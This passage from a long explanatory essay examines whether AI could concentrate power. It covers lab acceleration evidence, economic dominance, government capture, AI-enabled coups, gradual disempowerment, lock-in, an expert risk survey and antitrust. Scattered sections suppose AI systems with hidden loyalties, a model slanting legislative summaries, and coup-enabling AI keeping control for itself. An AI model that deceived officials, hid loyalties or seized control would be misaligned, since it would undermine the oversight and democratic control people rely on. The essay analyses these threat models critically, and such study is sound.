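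A steady six-month lead could also be enough if AI reaches some critical threshold. For example, the first company to build a model that could defeat any other country's cyber defenses would be the only one with that capability for six months. That might not be long enough to use it, though. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb.

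### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. They tentatively credit AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at around 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

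That would be a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, while a lot of research consists of deciding which question to ask. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

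Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a warning that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, could be less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. He gets his date by extending a recent trend at one company, and that trend is uncertain.

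In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists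 design, train and debug new models. This is a much weaker claim than Mowshowitz's, because a lab with such help can still depend on its scientists.

Some of the acceleration also comes from advances that benefit every lab. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in 2024, and its main competitors had their own within months. This is the middle case in the table above.

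### How easily rivals can follow

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a lead depended mainly on compute instead of algorithms, the companies with the most chips would be very hard to catch.

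A rough calculation gives a sense of how many others could afford that. If a chip of the H100 class manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish such a run in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That many chips is well under 1% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. By this reckoning, dozens of companies and governments could afford the final run, if they knew how to do it.

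backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the disclosure as bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of advanced AI by monitoring large data centers. For the fear that one company will run away with the technology, the same fact is reassuring. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan wrote only about "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

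Knowing how to do it is the harder part. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with ten times as many chips can test many more ideas, and it may keep what it learns secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But secrets leak when engineers change employers and when rivals train on a leading model's output.

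Revenue can also widen a company's lead, because a better model earns more money, which pays for more compute, which helps build a still better model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But OpenAI, long the larger company, was growing three to four times a year while Anthropic was growing about tenfold. If this loop rewarded whoever was ahead, OpenAI would have grown faster than Anthropic.

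If Anthropic had doubled its speed and no other lab had, it should have been pulling ahead by autumn 2026, but different labs were still taking first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. So far, whatever speeds up one leading lab seems to reach the others fairly soon. The leading labs as a group may still be moving further ahead of everyone else, which would concentrate power in a few companies rather than one.

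### Economic dominance

A company with a secure lead would still have to turn it into control over other people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how this could happen through ordinary business. He presents it as an unlikely extreme that deserves attention because the outcome would be so bad.

In his scenario, governments want economic growth and fear foreign competitors, so they give AI companies their own favorable laws. The companies use this advantage to buy other businesses, including energy and logistics firms, until a large part of the economy belongs to what he calls an "AI black hole". Because the technology matters to national security, the companies also become partners of the state. They can then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off access to AI, much as a union can stop a factory by calling a strike.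 But a strike by one union usually stops one industry, while a single AI supplier might serve a country's banks, hospitals and tax office.

Some of the early moves resemble current events. The largest firms are signing energy contracts and leases that last decades, and Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws. The threat to cut off customers looks weak as long as they can switch to another supplier, as Anthropic's customers could when its best models were off the market in June. Carvalho notes that this route depends on how well the leading firms are protected from competition, so its plausibility depends on the evidence about how easily rivals can follow them.

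### Capture of government

A company doesn't need to own the economy to gain power if it can get officials to act for it. AI firms already use the familiar tools of campaign money, lobbying and jobs for former officials, with mixed results so far. As governments use AI for more of their own work, a company could gain a new kind of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that politicians will increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

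Suppose a Senate committee uses one company's model to summarize 4,000 public comments on a bill about AI liability. The model leaves out nothing important, but it consistently describes the industry's objections more fully than everyone else's. This could sway the committee without a bribe or even a meeting with a lobbyist. The staff may never notice, because they read the summary instead of the comments. xAI's changes to Grok show that a company can shift a model's political answers on purpose, but the slant could also arise by accident.

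A committee can protect itself by using a second company's model or having someone read a sample of the comments. The danger grows when the volume of material makes both impractical, or when all the models lean the same way. People still write and check most laws, and the companies have had little success in Congress.

The government can also capture companies. A president who can pull a company's best product from the market has considerable influence over what that company builds and for whom. Carvalho's scenario ends with government and companies so intertwined that it is hard to tell which has captured the other.

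### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster and more violent route, in which a few people use AI to take or keep control of a country illegally. These people could include heads of government, military leaders and AI company executives.

Their main point is that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep offices running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, the officer in charge of a Berlin Wall crossing opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. A government that used obedient machines in place of such officers would not face that risk.

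Davidson and his coauthors see particular danger if advanced AI systems are loyal to individuals instead of laws or institutions, if such a loyalty is hidden, or if one small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems. All three are easier to arrange where few people oversee the technology. None of them requires a private monopoly, since a president who commands an automated military might not need any company's permission.

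Today's technology falls well short of what a coup of this kind would require. Armies already use AI to choose targets, but they are still made up of people, as are courts, tax offices and power companies. A group that relied on AI systems instead would also need them to be dependable. If the systems seized a country but did not hand it over to the group, they could remain in control themselves. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but careless people have started many coups.

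### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a coup, a conspiracy or any sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also need people. The researchers suspect this dependence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

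Workers have leverage because employers need them to do the work. If nurses strike, the hospital must negotiate with them or turn patients away. But if AI systems and robots can do nearly all of its work, the hospital can let the strike go on indefinitely. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to paying workers, so this leverage has been worth a great deal.

Consumers would lose their influence over what companies make if wages disappeared and nothing replaced them. Household spending makes up around 70% of US output, so companies make what households want, but most households get their money from work. Without wages or a replacement for them, households would have less to spend, and companies would earn more by serving other businesses, and eventually AI systems, than by selling groceries.

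Citizens might keep the right to vote but have less influence through it. States have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led states to extend education and political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments built up an educated workforce and the countries became democracies about two generations later. They contrast this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rulers of these states don't need to tax the public and can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would be in a similar position.

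Competition pushes toward this outcome even if nobody wants it. A company that has people review every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its military under slow human control may fear one that no longer does. The early signs could even be encouraging. In one simple model the paper adapts, wages rise at first, as people concentrate on the tasks machines still can't do, and then collapse before automation is complete.

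Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well, perhaps on government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The paper treats permanent disempowerment of either kind as an existential catastrophe.

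Kulveit and colleagues argue that if workers lose their wages, taxing AI profits to send everyone a check would only move the problem. The public would then depend on the government for its income, and the government would no longer need the public's taxes. A ruling party that could stop the checks would have more power over its citizens than any employer has today.

### Whether people would lose their leverage

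Oil states are weaker evidence than they seem. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a great deal. The United States and most of Europe would enter an age of AI with elections, courts and a free press in place.

Retired people are also a problem for the theory. Most of them do no paid work, and few could fight in an army, yet politicians in rich democracies treat their pensions as nearly untouchable because retirees vote. A defender of the theory could answer that retirees live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day and would not tolerate a government that abandoned the old. If nobody worked or served, that protection would be gone. The disagreement is therefore about whether voting would still give people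 power if the government needed neither their work nor their military service. There is no clear historical test, because no large country has ever been able to do without its people.

The scenarios also combine assumptions that may not fit together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this line of argument, observes that such accounts assume people gradually lose influence while AI keeps advancing without interruption. But mass unemployment would probably disrupt AI companies too. Households with no income can't pay for chatbots or for the products of businesses that use AI, and angry voters can block data centers. Carvalho thinks the economy might shrink in his scenario, which would make it harder to keep paying for new chips.

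People can delegate work to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can still hire another supplier or go back to timers. It loses control only if its staff forget how the old system worked, it signs away its right to end the contract, or it can no longer tell when something has gone wrong.

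This argument doesn't require a few giant firms, which makes it awkward for Hawley's claim. A hundred competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as five, and competition might speed up the process. Carvalho similarly thinks AI could break the mutual dependence between elites and workers whether or not the leading companies have lasting protection from competition. Breaking up the largest firms would therefore leave much of the danger in place. Concentration would add to the danger because fewer people would have any control, and they would find it easier to act together.

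### Lock-in

Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, his heirs quarreled, the army changed sides, the economy failed or he lost a war. Spain, for example, held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died. A catastrophe would be permanent only if none of these events could end it, which is why lock-in is the most speculative part of the argument.

AI could prevent some of the events that end dictatorships. AI soldiers that can't defect would prevent mutinies, and constant automated surveillance might stop a revolt before it started. A regime could also train its AI systems to keep following its founder's instructions after the founder died, which might settle the succession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists such mechanisms for locking in values among the challenges of very rapid progress, along with "human takeover" by whoever controls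 AI far more capable than humans.

Rapid technological change could make mistakes harder to correct. The paper considers a century's worth of change happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, but the people managing it would have thought no faster. Standard Oil was dominant for three decades before a court ordered its breakup. At ten times the pace of change, those decades would have brought three centuries' worth of new technology, and the order would have come in a world very different from the one described in the complaint. Courts could use AI to work faster, but some delays, such as the time between elections, exist for good reasons.

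Rulers would have difficulty preventing the other ways their control could end. A regime that controlled one country would still face others with their own AI, so a permanent lock-in would need worldwide control or an agreement among the major powers. AI hardware wears out and becomes outdated within a few years, so the rulers would have to keep a long international supply chain running. They would also need to be sure that systems more capable than themselves would always obey them. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Nothing in the evidence about today's AI firms comes near that standard.

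The standard is so high partly because it requires permanent harm. If a regime used AI to stay in power for sixty years and people eventually recovered, Grey and Segerie would not count it as existential, but it would still take up most of the lives of the people under it. The case for taking the earlier steps seriously therefore doesn't depend on proving the last one.

### Companies and governments

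Hawley writes about companies, but several of these routes fit governments better. The two start from very different positions:

| | AI company | National government |
|---|---|---|
| Means of force | Private security guards | Police, prisons and armed forces |
| Source of money | Customers and investors | Taxes it can compel people to pay |
| Who can remove its leaders | Directors, whom founders may control | Voters, in a democracy |
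| Alternatives for the public | A rival's product | Moving to another country |
| Access to frontier models | Builds its own | Buys access or orders companies to provide it |

The federal government has far more money than the AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was less than 1% of what the government spends in a year. Force matters more than money, because a government can arrest an executive, seize a data center or cut off its electricity. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market simply by issuing an order. To defy a government, a company would have to secretly build machines that could defeat an army.

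Rival companies are also a check. They already back opposing sides in elections, as in the Bores race, and each lab has a commercial reason to expose another's misconduct. This check would weaken if the labs merged, if one bought control of its competitors, or if the government combined them in a single project. Lab employees can also resist. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff used their leverage to restore an executive, but they could also use it against one. A lab's researchers would lose this leverage if the lab no longer needed them to do its research.

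The worst concentrations of power in the twentieth century were in governments, such as those of Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany, which controlled or intimidated their countries' large companies. Those governments needed millions of willing or frightened people to run their camps, armies and informer networks. If AI made many of these people unnecessary, it would remove a limit on government power that companies have never been in a position to reach.

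Private concentration can also be harmful. Nobody outside Meta can remove Mark Zuckerberg the way voters can remove a president, and a company could do a great deal of damage without an army by shaping what officials know. Private and government power may also combine. A government that wants extreme power could take over three or four laboratories more easily than three hundred, and it could immediately use their chips, staff and models.

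## How experts rate the risk

Researchers have no past cases from which to calculate the odds of these outcomes, so they have asked specialists for their judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. The experts put "power centralization", the category closest to Hawley's complaint, among the five most severe.

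### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other experts' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity means nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points show how likely an expert thought each level was over the next five years, so 18 points on "catastrophic" means an 18% chance. Experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

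Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives each risk an average severity. Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 13 on minor, 30 on substantial, 34 on severe and 18 on catastrophic. The average is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.34 × 4 + 0.18 × 5 = 3.47.

Power centralization scored 3.47 under business as usual, with an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The other four numbers in the example are made up.

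| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 44% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 39% |
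| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less | At least 22% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

The order of these five risks means little, because power centralization is only 0.02 points behind the three that tie for first, and its interval overlaps all the others. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

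In a separate question, experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Power centralization came second, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). Of the experts, 23.5% chose it, nearly twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

### Whether mitigations would help

With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimate for power centralization drops from 18.0% to 11%, a relative fall of

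(18.0 − 11) ÷ 18.0 ≈ 39%.

The estimate for dangerous capabilities falls by about 44%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics falls by about 58%. One panelist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits.

The figures show more clearly that power centralization is a stubborn risk than that it is the most stubborn one. Its chance falls less with mitigation than the chances of three other leading risks, but the difference from weapons and cyberattacks could be due to rounding. The study gives the chances after mitigation as whole percentages, so the true fall could be from 36% to 42% for power centralization and from 40% to 45% for weapons. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm also remain slightly more likely than power centralization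 after mitigation, at 12% each.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One panelist wrote that "Pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition" and added that antitrust moves slowly. Someone who read the scenario this way was estimating what would happen if laboratories tested their models more carefully, and there is little reason to expect that to make the largest companies less powerful. The 11% is therefore weak evidence about what breaking up a company or opening its data centers to rivals would achieve.

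Another panelist did consider larger measures and thought that only a regulatory intervention "of unprecedented scale" would be enough. As evidence, this expert cited the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, which make up 38% of the index's value, and wrote that their share had roughly quadrupled in five years. That can't be right, because the share would then have been under 10% in 2020, when Apple, Microsoft and Amazon alone made up more than 15%. The share has risen, but by less than the panelist believed when rating the risk.

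### What counts as power centralization

The definition comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into 24 categories. The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, and the inequality that results.

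The category therefore combines two separate fears. Someone who expects shareholders to keep nearly all the profits from AI could give it a high rating, and so could someone who expects a dictatorship. The category also isn't limited to companies, since a government or an army is an entity too. The database has a separate category for inequality and unemployment, but the definition of power centralization shown to the experts also included inequality.

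### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and a risk could reach the top level through any of them. These three matter most for concentrated power:

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Damage to democracy | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

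These thresholds are uneven. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US GDP and less than half of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026, yet it counts the same as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

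The panel's 18% could therefore overstate or understate the danger. It may include financial losses that the world would recover from in a few years. But it may leave out a dictator seizing a single country, because the scale classes an authoritarian takeover as only severe.

Experts' ideas of harm could differ widely. One panelist feared that established companies would use their control of compute and distribution to squeeze new laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab until the laboratories' investors lost everything. The panelist estimated those losses at $100 million to $10 billion and therefore chose "severe", the same level as an authoritarian takeover.

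The survey also didn't require experts to explain step by step how concentrated power would lead to a catastrophe, which is what Sienicki and Sienicki ask for. Some panelists described a route in their comments. One imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance. But the results don't show how much of the 18% comes from that route, from a coup or from a financial crash.

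### Who rated it

Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own fields. Of the 272 people on the panel, 80 named power centralization as one of their fields, so the 18% reflects the views of at most about 80 people.

People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than their colleagues. The question about top concerns was open to the whole panel, which partly avoids this problem. But 23.5% of 272 is only 64 people, fewer than the number of specialists, so this doesn't prove that the concern extends much beyond them.

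The panel was also partly self-selected. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Only nine respondents said they worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, compared with 102 at universities. About 79% lived in Europe or North America. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since employees of frontier AI companies may know more about their companies' power but also have reasons to play it down.

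An average can hide sharp disagreement, too. If 60 specialists gave a catastrophe a 5% chance and 20 gave it 57%, the average would be

(60 × 5 + 20 × 57) ÷ 80 = 18%,

even though nobody's own estimate was near 18%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged most over the chance of catastrophe and list power centralization among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no past cases to anchor the estimates.

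The ratings are also a year old. Since the last round, the government has forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, AI super PACs have lost most of their close races, and METR has found signs that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The first two might have lowered experts' estimates and the third might have raised them.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and few people have a record of accurately predicting events this rare. In long-range forecasting studies, "superforecasters", who have predicted other events unusually well, often give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do.

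Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest of these is about a fiftieth of the panel's figure for power centralization alone. However, the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's. A bloodless worldwide dictatorship would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in a tournament that counts only deaths. Both sets of estimates could therefore be right, and nobody has asked both groups the same question about concentrated power.

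Saeri and colleagues write that the panel's judgments are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on the platform Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Even if they are right, the true risk of power centralization could be as low as 1.8%, a tenth of the panel's estimate.

The other results give more reason to suspect that the estimates run high. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each had exactly that chance and they were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

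1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The study warns against adding up the risks this way because they are probably correlated. For example, an AI-enabled cyberattack might count under several categories. But even if a single event caused all the catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe would still be at least 21.5%, the highest individual estimate.

The lowest estimates also look high. Even with mitigations, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, so part of every estimate may come from the question's format. This would affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison between risks, so the comparison is more reliable.

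Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American dam-safety guidelines. Engineers can check their estimates against the records of thousands of dams, whereas the panel's figures, according to the study, summarize what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The figures are a good reason to take power centralization as seriously as weapons or cyberattacks, but a poor basis for telling the public that there is an 18% chance of disaster.

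### How official reports treat it

The panel gave the main responsibility for most of the 24 risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. It rated the companies that supply chips, cloud services and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility. That low responsibility rating fits poorly with the fact that a few of these companies own most of the compute, though some, such as Google, are also developers.

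The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, warned in a section on market concentration that a few large technology companies could gain a lot of power over how AI is developed and used. It also warned that if banks and hospitals all rely on a few models, a fault in one could disrupt them all at once. This could happen even if no company sought power over anyone.

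The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), no longer has a section on the subject. Its two sections on systemic risks cover the labor market and human autonomy. But India's technology minister mentions concentration of power in a foreword, as one of the wider impacts that the report reviews.

Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. The change doesn't mean they decided the risk of concentrated power was small. The writing group included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who had written about AI-enabled coups, and Raymond Douglas, who helped develop the theory of gradual disempowerment. Still, a government that uses the contents page as a checklist will find cyberattacks and biological weapons but not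 concentrated power.

The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to meet their obligations under its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how companies should identify and analyze risks from the most advanced models, decide whether those risks are acceptable and reduce them if they aren't. An appendix includes "risks from concentration of power" in a long list of examples that companies must draw on when deciding which risks to assess.

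A second, shorter list names the risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power isn't on that list. A company has to consider it, but can skip the assessment if it concludes that its model poses no such risk.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension among the drafters over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The paper describes the four mandatory risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns. One of them, harmful manipulation, does cover part of the problem, because it includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A company that secretly trained its model to slant the summaries it writes for legislators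 would fall under it.

The code's method is a poor fit for the rest because it assesses the risks from a particular model, while a company's power comes from its whole position, including its data centers, customers and earlier models. Ten successive models could each add a little to that power and still pass their own assessments.

### What the laboratories' own frameworks cover

Frontier AI labs also publish frameworks describing how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. GovAI traces parts of the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act back to these frameworks. Lawmakers who use them as a starting point may therefore overlook risks that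 the companies left out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five laboratories' frameworks as of November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

| Company | Main risks in its framework, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research; cyberattacks under evaluation |
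| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that does AI research; misaligned AI |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control |

None of the five lists concentration of power. Anthropic's row in the table describes an older policy. The company has revised its framework several times since, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

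This may be partly because the frameworks rely heavily on tests of what a model can do. A laboratory can ask biologists whether a model's instructions would help someone make a pathogen, and hold back the model if they would, but no test of a model can show whether its owner has too much influence in Washington. Three of the laboratories do track AI's ability to speed up AI research, which could give one company a runaway lead. But that ability would also be a commercial advantage for a laboratory that found it in its own model.

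That conflict of interest is probably the larger obstacle. Stronger security against theft protects the public from dangerous models and also protects the company's property. But a company that treated its own power as a serious risk might have to share its best models, accept outside directors or stop growing, and its competitors would benefit if it acted alone.

### What the largest companies disclose

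In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched companies' annual reports and policies for this concern. They collected 539 public documents in early 2026 from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model identified passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and a person checked the results for each company.

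None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralization as a risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.0%, with an interval of 0.0% to 2.7%, so probably no more than about 27 of them acknowledge it. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks.

These results cover only what companies publish. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, or mention one and do nothing. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some action on AI risks, but they seldom specified which risk the action addressed. The study therefore can't show how many companies are doing something about concentrated power, though it seems unlikely that many have a serious program they never mention.

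The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because none of them had publicly traded shares. This is a large gap because executives at OpenAI and Anthropic discuss the dangers of AI far more openly than most companies do. But 13 of the top 100 companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI themselves. Eleven of those 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and none acknowledged the risk of power centralization.

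Companies may be unlikely to make such an admission in their annual reports, because they use the risk sections to tell investors what could hurt the company, and a dominant position in AI usually helps it. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that companies tend to report dangers to their own finances and neglect those that harm everyone else. A bank that depends on one AI supplier has a financial reason to worry about concentration, but no company in the sample mentioned it, even in the industries that experts considered extremely vulnerable to it.

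## What has been proposed, and where the critics part

The largest companies don't report their own power as a risk, so most proposals for reducing it come from legislators, regulators and academics. Many of these proposals would give some of that power to the federal government, and critics who agree about the problem often disagree about whether the government should have it.

### What antitrust law can reach

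US antitrust law allows a company to be large, and even to have a monopoly if it won it fairly. To break up a company, the government normally has to prove that it excluded competitors or bought them in deals that lessened competition. Nvidia has a very large share of AI chip sales, but its customers stay largely because the chips are good and it is hard to switch to other software, so its share alone isn't enough for an antitrust case.

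Baker, in *Finding Common Ground Among Antitrust Reformers*, sorts the people who argue about these rules into three camps. Antimonopolists, including Warren, oppose concentration itself, even when a large firm is efficient. Centrist reformers want stronger rules but aim them at market power, a firm's ability to charge more or pay less than competition would allow. Conservatives mostly defend the rules courts have developed since the late 1970s. In cloud computing, where three firms make 61% of sales but the HHI is only moderate, an antimonopolist could object to the firms' position as it stands, while a centrist would first want to know whether customers are overpaying.

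Lawsuits are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won a ruling in 2024, but a year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost at trial in November 2025. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* recommends rules that apply before harm occurs, because courts decide one case at a time and have narrowed many antitrust doctrines over forty years.

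In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI ($13.75 billion in reported investment), Amazon's with Anthropic ($8 billion) and Google's with Anthropic ($2.55 billion). The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to have exclusive deals. The laboratories had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

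The staff identified three things to watch when a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory. The company might limit other laboratories' access to its chips. Contracts and technical barriers might make it costly for the laboratory to switch suppliers. The company might also use what it learned about the laboratory's methods, finances and customers to build competing products.

The staff only described the contracts and didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismisses the report as containing no disturbing findings, but the report can't show that the companies acted legally. Both laboratories have since added suppliers, which has eased the worry about switching. But Amazon and Google still invest in Anthropic while building models that compete with it, so the worry about confidential information remains.

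### Separating infrastructure from AI models

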